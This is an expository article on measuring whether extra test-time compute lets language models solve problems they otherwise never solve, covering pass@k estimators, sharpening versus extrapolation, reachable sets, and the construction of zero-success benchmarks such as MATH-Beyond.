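# Testing whether extra test-time compute solves problems a language model otherwise never solves

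## Attempts, pass@k and test-time compute

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Models usually score higher on mathematics and programming problems when they are allowed more of it, whether they reason for longer or answer the same question many times. Researchers call this use of extra compute test-time scaling.

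Extra test-time compute can raise a model's score in two ways. It may make the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, or it may let the model solve problems it had never solved. The difference matters to anyone paying for the compute, because a model that has only become more reliable could have solved the same problems with many short attempts instead of one long computation. If the model is solving new problems, more compute can bring harder problems within its range. Telling the two cases apart requires some tools, mostly from elementary probability.

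### Sampling and marking an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A program draws one token at random using those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. To control how random the draws are, the program divides every score by a setting called the temperature before the conversion. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Many researchers also exclude the least likely tokens. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability.

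Because sampling is random, a model can give a different text each time it receives the same prompt. An attempt is one complete answer, sampled independently of the model's other answers.

Most of an attempt now consists of reasoning. Models do better on arithmetic and logic when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it from a 2022 prompting technique to models that developers train to reason at length. The reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so experimenters set a limit. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed 131,072 tokens per answer in mathematics or programming and marked a missing answer as wrong. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b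 on competition mathematics with a limit of 81,920 tokens. At high reasoning effort, 2,399 of 14,880 attempts (16%) hit the limit, while none did at low effort.

When there are thousands of attempts, a program or model called a verifier has to mark each answer right or wrong automatically. In mathematics, the language model typically puts its final answer in a box, separate from its reasoning, and a program extracts it and compares it with the key, as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the submitted code on unit tests, and for formal proofs, a proof checker checks every step. Where no such check exists, a second model can score the answer, though with less certainty. A verifier that compares only final answers gives a lucky guess the same mark as sound reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026)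 raises this objection against the usual mathematics scores.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also uses a verifier. The training program samples several solutions to a question from the model, and the verifier returns 1 for each correct solution and 0 for each incorrect one. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded solutions more probable and the others less so. *ReSyn* (2026) describes this loop, which repeats over many questions. If every sampled solution to a question is wrong, the program has no correct solution to reinforce. Training also has a token limit, and Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Cache* that a model rewarded only for answers within the limit learns to stop near it. Distillation instead trains a student model to match the outputs of a stronger teacher.

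### From the solve rate to pass@k

The solve rate, p, is the probability that one attempt at a given problem is correct when the prompt, sampling settings and token limit are fixed. It can vary widely between problems in the same test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives three examples. Codex had a solve rate of 0.9 on a function that adds 1 to every element of a list, and 0.17 on a function that sums the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. Its solve rate was 0.005, or one success in 200 attempts on average, on a function that decodes a string whose characters another function has shifted around in groups of three.

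Suppose now that a model makes k attempts at one problem. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Since the attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. The probability that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With ten attempts, Codex is almost certain to solve the first problem and has an 84% chance of solving the second, but only a 5% chance of solving the third. Its chance on the third rises to 39% with a hundred attempts and 99% with a thousand. If the solve rate for a problem is exactly zero, the chance stays at zero no matter how many attempts Codex makes.

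For a set of problems, pass@k is the average of these values, and the averaging has to come last. Suppose one problem has a solve rate of 0.9 and another has a solve rate of 0. Ten attempts at each will almost surely solve the first and never the second, so pass@10 is 50%. Averaging the solve rates first, to 0.45, and putting that into the formula would incorrectly give 99.7%.

At k = 1, pass@k is the average solve rate, which is what most people mean by accuracy. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) notes that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems with a solve rate above zero and no longer shows how reliably the model solves them.

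### Estimating it from a batch of attempts

Nobody can read off p directly. An experimenter samples n attempts at a problem, counts the c correct ones, and has to estimate pass@k from those two numbers. The obvious method is to put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen and colleagues showed that this comes out too low on average, and used a different estimator, with n at least as large as k:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

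Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator is the number of ways to pick k of the n attempts, and the numerator is the number of those picks that contain only failures.

With n = 10 attempts, c = 1 correct and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five attempts, and C(9, 5) = 126 of them miss the correct one. The estimate is therefore 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. This is right because half the attempts are picked, so the correct one has an even chance of being among them. The obvious method gives 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41 because it treats each attempt as if it were returned to the pool after being drawn, so that the same failure could be picked twice.

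The better answer is 0.5, even though a model with a true solve rate of p = 0.1 has a true pass@5 of 0.41, because a batch of ten attempts from such a model will not always contain exactly one success. Any five attempts picked from the batch are independent, so they include a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5. The estimator averages over all such picks, so its expected value is correct. Over many batches of ten from this model, it averages 0.41, while the obvious method averages 0.35. Neither method is reliable on a single small batch, because all ten attempts fail about 35% of the time, and both methods then return zero for a problem that the model solves one time in ten.

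Chen and colleagues sampled 200 attempts per problem and reported pass@k for k up to 100. On their 164 programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. In 2024, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem in *Large Language Monkeys* and found that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising. For the small model Gemma-2B, that share rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on a set of competitive programming problems. Newer reasoning models start much higher and still improve with more attempts. For 20 model configurations on 120 competition mathematics problems, Hariri and colleagues found a median pass@1 of 56.49% and a median pass@80 of 82.08%.

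### Parallel and sequential scaling

Repeated sampling is the simplest form of parallel scaling, which uses test-time compute for many independent attempts. In practice, a method must then select one answer to submit. It can take a majority vote over the final answers, run candidate programs on any example tests that come with the problem, or use a model to judge the attempts.

A method can produce a correct answer but pick a wrong one, so researchers distinguish coverage from final accuracy. Coverage is the share of problems for which a method produces a correct answer at any point, whether or not it picks that answer. For k independent attempts, coverage equals pass@k. Yang and colleagues express final accuracy as coverage times the share of covered problems on which the method picks a correct candidate.

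The second factor can be surprisingly poor. Of the models Hariri and colleagues tested, the one with the highest single-attempt accuracy scored 75.56% and had a pass@80 of 91.67%. Voting over its 80 answers raised its accuracy only to 78.33%, and choosing the answer with the highest average token log probability instead lowered it to 65.83%. Yang and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and changed only the selection rule. Five models had each written up to three programs for each of 100 problems. When each model judged its own candidates, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct, compared with 453 when a program picked the candidate that passed the most example tests. Selection rules don't change which solutions a model can produce, so coverage is the better measure of whether extra compute yields new solutions.

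Sequential scaling spends test-time compute on attempts that build on earlier ones. A crude version, described in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), extends a single chain of thought by suppressing the token that ends the reasoning and appending the word "Wait". Other methods work on whole answers. In Self-Refine, the model writes an answer, critiques it, revises it using the critique, and repeats the process. In the Reasoning Cache method of Wu and colleagues, the model reasons up to a fixed length, summarises what it has tried and concluded, discards the reasoning, and starts again from the summary. This allows the total reasoning to grow long while keeping each stretch short. Recursive self-aggregation, a hybrid method, keeps a pool of answers and writes each new one from a few old ones chosen at random.

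The formula for pass@k fails here because the attempts are no longer independent and no single p applies to all of them. A second attempt that starts from a good summary of the first may be much more likely to succeed than a fresh one, but it may also repeat the first one's mistake. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, describe the hope that earlier answers could lead a model to lines of reasoning it would hardly ever produce in an independent attempt. Coverage can still be measured for such methods by marking every answer along the way. A fair comparison between sequential and parallel attempts requires giving both the same token budget, meaning the number of tokens each may generate on a problem.

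### Two ways from 40% to 70%

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use Reasoning Cache, with a training budget of 16,000 tokens. Its accuracy on problems from the November 2025 round of HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 40% to about 70% as the test budget grew from 16,000 to 512,000 tokens. The two percentages don't show whether the gain came from problems the model otherwise never solves.

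An invented set of ten problems shows why. Two different changes to a model each raise its accuracy from 40% to 70%. The base model is the model before either change. The entries are solve rates.

| Problems | Base model | After change A | After change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One easy problem | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Six shaky problems | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Three never-solved problems | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
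| Average | 40% | 70% | 70% |

Change A made the shaky problems reliable, which is sharpening. Change B left them as they were and solved the three that the base model never solved, which is extrapolation. The two changes give the same average, but their results differ when each problem gets ten attempts. Change B then reaches 99.9%, while the base model reaches 69.9%, level with change A. Giving the base model ten attempts per problem would therefore have achieved the same improvement as change A.

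Some evidence supports the suspicion that much reported progress resembles change A. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) observed that with 1,024 attempts, many open base models already solve nearly every problem in MATH-500 and AIME 2024, two standard mathematics tests. When the single-attempt score on those tests improves, very little of the gain can come from anything but sharpening.

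Comparing pass@k over a whole test helps, but the score is still an average, so gains on some problems can cancel losses on others. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, work out how the weight on each problem changes with k. A small change in a problem's solve rate p changes its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. At k = 1 that factor is 1 for every problem. At k = 100 it is about 61 for a problem with a solve rate of 0.005 and about a millionth for one at 0.17. In one of their experiments, distillation raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 by 7.8 percentage points and lowered pass@1024 by 16.7. The model had improved on some problems and got worse on others, and k determined which change dominated the score.

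A more direct measurement takes only the problems in the bottom row of the table, which the base model has not solved in a large, stated number of attempts. Before any averaging, it counts how many of them the changed model or the longer computation solves.

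## Sharpening and extrapolation

Sharpening means raising the solve rate on problems that the base model already solves in some attempts. Extrapolation means solving problems that the base model does not solve within a stated number of independent attempts. Both terms apply to individual problems, so a single training run can sharpen a model on some problems and extrapolate on others. A test-time method can do either without changing the model's parameters.

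Whether a method has sharpened or extrapolated depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, and a new method solves it every time. The method has almost certainly extrapolated if the budget is ten attempts, but has only sharpened if it is 10,000. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) keeps the comparison fair by giving the models before and after training the same large budget. If problems that were unsolved before training become solvable within that budget, training has extended what the model can solve. If only pass@1 has improved, training has mainly shifted probability among answers the base model could already give.

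Sharpening also has an older, narrower sense. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the word for any process that shifts a model toward its most confident responses without an answer key. Sampling at a low temperature does this roughly. This helps when the model's most confident answers tend to be right and hurts when they tend to be wrong. In research on zero-success sets, sharpening refers to the solve rate, and an external verifier determines which answers are correct.

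### Reasoning past the training length

Some papers use "extrapolation" in a different sense. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) use it to mean that a model keeps improving on hard problems as it reasons beyond the largest token budget used in training. Wu, Qu and colleagues formalize the same idea for Reasoning Cache, saying that a model extrapolates if its accuracy at the test budget exceeds its accuracy at the training budget. A better name is length extrapolation, because the term describes how long the model reasons and doesn't specify which problems it solves.

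A toy model from Setlur and colleagues shows how much the two senses can differ. A language model makes a series of independent guesses within one chain of reasoning, always detects a correct guess, and stops there. If each guess has a 10% chance of being right, a chain with room for one guess succeeds 10% of the time, and a chain with room for 16 succeeds 1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 81% of the time. For a model trained only on one-guess chains, that is impressive length extrapolation. Yet 16 separate attempts of one guess each would have the same 81% chance of including a correct answer, so the longer chain solves nothing that repeated sampling would miss. Conversely, a model may learn to solve a problem its base model never solved while using chains well within the training length.

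Setlur and colleagues also report that their trained model has a higher pass@32 than its base model on two competition mathematics tests, and they conclude that training did more than sharpen. That does not follow under the definition used here, because training can also raise pass@32 on problems the base model could already solve. If it raises the solve rate on such a problem from 1% to 5%, pass@32 rises from 28% to 81%. Wu, Qu and colleagues checked whether their own gains were only sharpening by running a further test on problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

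### Reachable sets

To separate sharpening from extrapolation, an experimenter has to compare two models problem by problem. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, introduced a vocabulary for this, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues simplified for their benchmark MATH-Beyond. A model's reachable set contains the problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Given the reachable sets of the base model and the changed model, every problem falls into one of four groups:

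| | Changed model solves it | Changed model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Base model solves it | Preservation | Shrinkage |
| Base model does not | Expansion | Out of reach for both |

In one comparison, Wu, Xuan and colleagues gave a base model and its trained version 2,048 attempts at each of 50 typo-correction problems. Each model solved 12, so coverage stayed at 24%. Both models solved ten of the same problems, but the trained version also solved two that the base model had not and failed on two that it had. This change isn't visible in the overall score.

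Mayilvahanan and colleagues turn the groups into rates. The expansion and shrinkage rates are shares of all the problems, here 2/50 = 4% each. The preservation rate is a share of the base model's reachable set, here 10/12 = 83%. Sharpening shows up in a fourth measure, consolidation, which is the share of preserved problems that the changed model solves with a single attempt. The changed model's pass@k is the expansion group plus the preservation group, divided by the number of problems, so a rise in pass@k on an ordinary test mixes new solutions with preserved ones.

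Tests where the base model can solve nearly all the problems, such as MATH-500, also leave little room for expansion. The remedy is to keep only problems outside the base model's reachable set. The changed model then has no reachable problems to preserve or lose, and every problem it solves counts as expansion, so its expansion rate equals its pass@k.

This simplified test uses only problems the base model fails, so it cannot detect whether training made the model lose the ability to solve others. A model that learns to solve three of these problems but forgets how to solve 300 easier ones will appear only to have improved. Measuring whether training made a model better overall also requires an ordinary test.

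### The argument, premise by premise

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that success on MATH-Beyond "requires more than re-weighting existing solution modes". The reasoning behind such a claim goes roughly as follows:

1. Sharpening raises solve rates only on problems where the base model has some success.
2. The base model has no success on the problems in a zero-success set.
3. Therefore a changed model that solves one of these problems has done more than sharpen.

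The conclusion follows if "success" means the same thing throughout, either a solve rate above zero or a correct answer that the experimenter observed. But each premise is safe under only one of these meanings, and that meaning is different for each premise.

Take the claim about sharpening, with success meaning a solve rate above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues prove a version of it for an idealised form of reward training. Let c be the base model's solve rate on a problem. Training multiplies the weight of every correct answer by the same factor w and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new solve rate is

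wc / (1 − c + wc)

If c is zero, the result is zero however large w is, so pure reweighting cannot produce a correct answer in that case. All correct answers gain by the same factor, so their proportions relative to one another don't change. In real training, however, all problems share the same parameters, so practice on one may help with another.

Reweighting can, however, greatly increase even a very small c. A factor of about 105 raises a solve rate of 0.0005 to 0.05. The base model would fail all of 256 attempts at such a problem 88% of the time, and all of 1,024 attempts 60% of the time, so the filter will let many of these problems into a zero-success set. The reweighted model then has a 56% chance of solving each one in 16 attempts and is nearly certain to do so in 256. It passes the test with answers the base model could already give. The premise that the base model never solves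 these problems is false, because the filter run showed only that it did not solve them in the attempts sampled.

The data of Wu, Xuan and colleagues show something close to this. On a set of dice problems, their base model solved nothing in four attempts per problem, while the trained model solved 82%. An experimenter who stopped there would report an expansion rate of 82%. But the base model reached 48% at 1,024 attempts and 100% at 8,192, and the expansion rate fell to zero. On a graph-colouring task, the trained model solved everything within eight attempts, while the base model reached 76% after 2,048 attempts and 90% after 4,096, where the sampling stopped. Wu, Xuan and colleagues class the dice problems as preservation and the graph-colouring task as expansion. With a larger budget, the graph-colouring task might also have been classed as preservation.

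The argument also fails if "success" means an observed correct answer. The base model then has no successes on the selected problems, but sharpening doesn't need one. Training can raise a solve rate of 0.0005 even if the filter run produced no correct answers.

It is still very probable that a changed model that repeatedly solves zero-success problems has a much higher solve rate on them than the base model. That can matter a good deal in practice, whether or not the changed model has acquired a new way of reasoning. At a solve rate of 0.0005, the first correct answer takes 2,000 attempts on average, and at 0.05 it takes 20. With 16,000 tokens per attempt, that is 32 million tokens compared with 320,000.

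A solve can have several explanations. Wu, Xuan and colleagues suggest two for the tasks on which they saw expansion. Perhaps the base model could do each part of a solution but seldom all of them in one attempt, and training made it combine them more reliably. Or training may have taught the model to write its answer in the form the verifier accepts. The team had already relaxed the answer format to help the base model, which makes the formatting explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

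### Why "never" needs a budget

Defining extrapolation more strictly, as solving a problem that the base model would not solve in any number of attempts, might avoid these difficulties. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for models that search a collection of documents before answering. A model's capability boundary, in this paper, contains every problem that the model has an above-zero chance of solving with unlimited attempts. Training expands the boundary if the trained model can solve some problem that the base model cannot solve "at any sampling budget".

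When a language model turns scores into probabilities, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so under plain sampling every text within the token limit has some chance of appearing, including a correct solution to any problem whose solution fits. A 300-token proof in which every token had a probability of one in a thousand would appear on average once in 10^900 attempts. Such a proof will never appear in practice, but because its probability is positive, the chance of success tends to 1 as the number of attempts grows without limit. Under the strict definition, the base model's boundary therefore already includes every problem whose solution fits within the token limit, so training cannot expand it.

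Some common sampling settings do make the probability of a solution exactly zero. If the program discards the least likely tokens before each draw, it can't produce a text that needs a discarded token. A token limit rules out any solution that is too long. These zeros depend on the settings as much as on the model, and raising the temperature or the limit may remove them.

It is also impossible to run unlimited attempts, and Zhai and colleagues ran 64 per problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64. Their main category contains questions that each need two linked searches. Out of 100 problems in that category, the trained model solved five that the base model did not, and the base model solved one that the trained model did not. These results don't establish what either model would solve with unlimited attempts.

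Their explanation of the gain is also hard to reconcile with their definition. They conclude that training reweighted strategies the base model already had, "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". If so, unlimited sampling from the base model would eventually have produced those strategies, and training did not expand the set by the strict definition. Reweighting and expansion are compatible if expansion is measured with a finite budget, because training made rare strategies common enough to appear within 64 attempts.

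Wu, Xuan and colleagues set a threshold, counting a problem as accessible if its solve rate exceeds a small positive number ε. They point out that n attempts will rarely reveal a solve rate far below 1/n. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, similarly count training as expansion when it raises the probability of a correct action above 1/k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts rises gradually around this threshold. It is about 10% when the solve rate is 0.1/k, about 63% at 1/k, and nearly 100% at 10/k.

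Yue and colleagues report that the base models in their experiments produced correct solutions at k = 128 or 1,024, which is a feasible number of attempts. This is their answer to the possible objection that any model will eventually guess a correct solution, so that success at large k reflects the number of attempts more than the model's ability. Their answer is a good reason to choose a compute budget that someone might really use. Others can check the claim "never solved in 1,024 attempts of at most 16,000 tokens, at a temperature of 0.6", but not the claim "cannot solve".

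### Whether compute can add anything to a fixed model

Training adds something new to a model, but a test-time method leaves the parameters unchanged, so it is unclear how it could extrapolate at all. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) express this doubt mathematically in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*.

They consider any procedure that sends a series of queries to a fixed model, possibly basing each query on earlier outputs, and then computes a final answer from the transcript. Long chains of thought and repeated sampling both fit this description. The procedure has no other source of information. Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model, T the transcript and R the final answer. The mutual information I(A; R) measures how much knowing R reduces the uncertainty about A. Once the question is given, what the transcript reveals about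 the answer can come only from the model, and the final answer comes only from the transcript. Information can get lost at each stage but cannot increase, so

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

with every term taken after the question is known. More queries make the transcript longer and leave the right-hand side unchanged.

This limit is severe for isolated facts. Suppose someone asks for a stranger's birthday, all 365 dates are equally likely, and the training data held no trace of it, so the model has no information about the answer. By Fano's inequality, any procedure for answering has an error rate of at least 1 − log 2 / log 365, or 88%. The actual error rate is higher, since a blind guess is wrong 364 times in 365. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues on 14 reasoning models are consistent with this. On three tests of factual recall, OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning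 tokens at its higher settings, with almost no change in accuracy.

The theorem limits facts the model lacks, not deductions it has yet to carry out. The statement of a mathematics problem determines the answer, even if finding it would take a week. Once the question is known, no uncertainty about A remains in the information-theoretic sense, so all three terms in the inequality are zero, which is compatible with the model being right every time. Fano's inequality does not support the sceptic here either, because in this form it assumes that the answer is still random after one has read the question. Mutual information does not measure the work needed to get from a question to its answer, which is what test-time compute is used for.

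Zhao and colleagues accept that their bound leaves this possibility open. They distinguish information-limited tasks from compute-limited ones, in which the model has the information it needs but has not fully used it. To illustrate this, they ran GPT-5 mini on hard research questions. With a search tool, more compute raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without one, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens made no difference. The contrast supports their point about missing facts, but it is weak evidence about deduction because every search brings in new documents, which the theorem does not cover.

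An invented example shows how deduction can find a solution that repeated sampling would probably miss. Suppose a solution takes five steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.2. A single attempt gets all five right with probability 0.2^5 = 0.00032, or once in 3,125 attempts, so a filter run of 256 attempts would find no success 92% of the time. Now suppose the model works on one step at a time, keeping a step when it is right and trying again when it is wrong. It needs an average of five tries per step, or 25 in all, with the same parameters and no outside information.

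The example depends on the model being able to tell a right step from a wrong one. Setlur and colleagues tested how much this matters with a small Llama model on two tasks. In Countdown, where a player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, the model was better at checking equations than at finding them. After training with short token budgets, it kept improving at test budgets 8 to 16 times as long as those used in training. On multiplication of long numbers, where the base model was poor at checking its work, 16 times the compute raised accuracy by at most 2%. Longer reasoning began to help when they first fine-tuned the model on worked multiplications that included checks. Their scores are averages over whole tests, so some of the improvement may be sharpening. But the multiplication result is hard to attribute to missing information, since the two numbers in the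 question determine the product.

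## How a zero-success set is built

To build a zero-success set, an experimenter runs the base model many times on a large collection of problems and keeps the ones it never solves. Hundreds of attempts per problem take a lot of compute, and standard tests contain few problems that current models never solve. A problem with a wrong answer key also looks the same as a very hard one, because correct attempts are marked wrong.

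Mayilvahanan and colleagues faced all of these difficulties when they built MATH-Beyond, and handled them with a series of filters. They ran the filters that needed little compute first, so that only a few problems reached the final one, which needed much more.

### Finding enough candidates

AIME 2024 has 30 problems. If a base model solves 27 of them at least once in 1,024 attempts, only three are left, and each counts for 33 percentage points of any later score. Experimenters therefore look for candidate problems in the much larger collections that developers assemble for training.

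These collections contain many unsolved problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 32 attempts, of up to 16,000 tokens each, at each problem in DAPO-Math-17K, a training collection of about 17,000 problems. The model solved fewer than half of them, which leaves more than 8,000 candidates for further testing.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues combined DAPO-Math-17K with a second training collection, DeepScaleR, giving 53,682 high-school competition math problems. They rejected the large collections DeepMath-103K and Big-Math because their compilers had deliberately chosen problems that models can solve. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model by 2025 standards, solves those problems in a few attempts. They also rejected NuminaMath because some of the models they planned to test had seen it in training. DeepScaleR carries some of the same risk of prior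 exposure, but they accepted it because the collection is large and nobody had filtered it to problems that open models can solve.

### From 53,682 problems to 184

The first filter removed problems that are awkward to mark. The team kept only those with a whole number as the answer, and dropped multiple-choice questions, questions containing Chinese characters and questions that refer to a missing figure. Marking programs often misjudge answers that are pairs of values or option letters, which can make a solved problem look unsolved. The filter left 34,515 problems.

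The team wanted to give 21 models 1,024 attempts at each of 34,515 problems, or about 742 million attempts in total. To reduce that number, they first ran a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's much larger R1. It made 16 attempts at each problem, about 552,000 in all, and the team discarded every problem it solved.

Sixteen attempts remove most easy problems but leave many that the model can solve only rarely. A problem has a 99.7% chance of being removed if its solve rate is 0.3, an 81% chance if it is 0.1, and only a 15% chance if it is 0.01. When the screening model later made 1,024 attempts at the 184 problems that had survived all the filters up to that point, it solved 85 of them.

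Those 85 do no harm, because the longer run identifies them. But a problem that the screen wrongly discards is never recovered. Weaker models such as OLMo-7B almost certainly fail on many problems that the screening model solved within 16 attempts, and MATH-Beyond contains none of those problems. It therefore leaves out many of the easier problems that OLMo-7B can't solve, which are probably the ones where training would show results first. Screening with the model to be trained avoids this, but the set then has to be rebuilt for every model.

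The team also kept only a random portion of the problems that passed the screen, which reduced the cost further. The benchmark's size therefore doesn't show how many such problems the original pool contained.

Next they checked the answer keys with two of OpenAI's stronger reasoning models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini. Each model attempted every problem twice, and the team kept a problem if at least one model reached the answer in the key. Finally, they compared the wording of the remaining 184 problems with six standard tests, including MATH-500 and AIME 2024 and 2025, and found no matches.

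The comparison matched only identical text, so it would miss a reworded or reformatted copy. In a sample of ten problems from the benchmark's hardest part, a question about counting functions that satisfy a condition modulo 17 appears twice, and the two copies differ only in typesetting.

### Why a stronger model must solve what remains

Wrong answer keys that would matter little in an ordinary test can ruin the result in a zero-success set, because filtering concentrates them. Suppose a collection of 10,000 problems has the wrong key for 1% of them, and the base model solves 98% of the others within 1,024 attempts. The filter leaves 198 hard problems and, barring lucky matches, all 100 problems with wrong keys, which now make up about a third of the set. Better reasoning would not help with those, so even a perfect method would score only 66%.

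When a stronger model independently reaches the answer in the key, the key is very likely right. The match also shows that the question contains enough information to answer it. Checking for this match removes most of the problems that can't be solved because they have a wrong key or too little information, though a model that saw a wrong key in training might repeat it.

MATH-Beyond excludes any problem that neither frontier model solves in two attempts, even if its answer key is correct. This limits how hard the benchmark can be, because every problem in it had already been solved by a leading model of 2025. The benchmark tests whether small models can solve problems beyond their previous range, and a high score would not mean that AI had solved anything new.

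### The final filter and the sets it produces

The last stage gave each of the 21 models 1,024 attempts at each of the 184 problems, nearly 4 million attempts in total. Each model had at most about 8 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, which here means models that researchers commonly use as a starting point for further training. The other ten, which the team called supplementary, had already received more training.

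Most of the models could write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. The Qwen2.5-Math and OLMo models were limited to 2,048 or 4,096, and a model can score zero on a problem solely because the limit cut off its solutions.

The project used more than 20,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. If all of that went into the final stage, each attempt took about 18 seconds on one chip. At the same rate, putting all 34,515 problems through the final stage would have taken about 3.7 million hours. The real figure would be lower, because models tend to write shorter answers to easier problems, but it would still be far more chip time than a university group could get.

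Mayilvahanan and colleagues defined several sets from the results. The table gives the two main ones, along with a stricter version of the intersection and some of the sets for individual models.

| Set | Which problems it contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Union | At least one of the 21 models failed | 181 |
| OLMo-7B | This model failed | 158 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | This model failed | 151 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-1.5B | This model failed | 115 |
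| Qwen3-8B | This model failed | 52 |
| Intersection | All 11 base models failed | 41 |
| Intersection over the whole suite | All 21 models failed | 13 |

"Failed" means no correct answer in 1,024 attempts. The union set has a weak entry requirement, which 181 of the 184 problems met. Qwen3-8B solved 129 of those 181 at least once, so the set is more a pool to draw from than a zero-success set. A score on the whole union set still mostly measures sharpening, at least for a model as strong as Qwen3-8B.

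The intersection set is a zero-success set for all the base models at once, which makes it convenient for comparing them. But it has only 41 problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. Its size also depends on which models the team included, because adding a model can only remove problems. Adding the ten supplementary models cuts the set to 13.

A test of whether training has extended what a particular model can solve should use that model's own zero-success set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues recommend rerunning the base model on the set before training, to confirm that its pass@k is still close to zero, and then running the trained model with the same number of attempts.

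### A set made for one model

Qu and colleagues needed problems that the model could not solve without help so that they could test their training method, POPE. It is meant to let reinforcement learning make progress even when every sampled solution is wrong, by showing the model the opening of a written solution during training.

The problems came from DAPO-Math-17K, AceReason, and Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics with written solutions and difficulty ratings. The Omni-MATH problems were limited to those rated 5 to 8. One of these is to find the smallest n for which there is a set of n different real numbers in which every member is the sum of k other members.

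The researchers kept a problem only if Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model they meant to train, failed in all of 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens. Their training runs used 256 such problems. An earlier version of the work, published in 2025 as *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, required only 32 failures. It used 165 problems with human-written solutions, from Omni-MATH, and 495 with solutions by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

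To test Reasoning Cache, Wu and colleagues followed the 2025 version but raised the requirement again. They sampled Omni-MATH problems on which the same Qwen3 model produced no correct answer in 256 independent attempts, "even when given sufficient reasoning budget". About 16,000 tokens is normally enough for this model. On the HMMT competition, 99.17% of its attempts reached a final answer within that length, so a higher limit would rarely have changed the outcome, though harder problems may need more tokens.

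Making a set for one model takes far fewer attempts. Confirming 165 problems with 256 attempts each takes 42,240 attempts, about 1% of the number in the last stage of MATH-Beyond. This total excludes attempts on problems that the model turns out to solve, but those can be few because the experimenter can stop at the first correct answer. For example, a problem with a solve rate of 0.1 takes ten attempts on average.

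The two designs also differ in how they establish that a problem has a solution. The Omni-MATH set relies on a human-written solution and does not require a frontier model to reproduce the answer. This allows harder problems, and according to the 2025 version, even strong proprietary models fail to solve many of the problems with human-written solutions. However, a mistake in a published answer would stay in the set unless someone read the solution and noticed.

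Qu and colleagues then measured a fresh baseline by running the unchanged model again on the selected problems. Its pass@16 was 7.42%, even though the selection rule had required 128 failures on every problem. A researcher who instead assumes a baseline of zero will credit the new method with some successes that the old model would also have had.

### Choosing the number of attempts

The right number of attempts depends partly on what the set is for. Qu and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem at each training step, so they needed problems on which eight attempts would almost always fail. A filter of 128 attempts is enough for that, because even a problem with a solve rate of 1/128 would produce a correct solution in only about 6% of groups of eight.

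A test of extrapolation needs more attempts, because the claim is that repeated sampling would not have found the solution. Mayilvahanan and colleagues give several reasons for stopping at 1,024. One is that standard tests are almost fully solved at that point while MATH-Beyond remains difficult. But MATH-Beyond is difficult at that point by construction, because they selected problems that were unsolved after 1,024 attempts. If they had stopped at 512, the set would have been difficult at 512 for the same reason.

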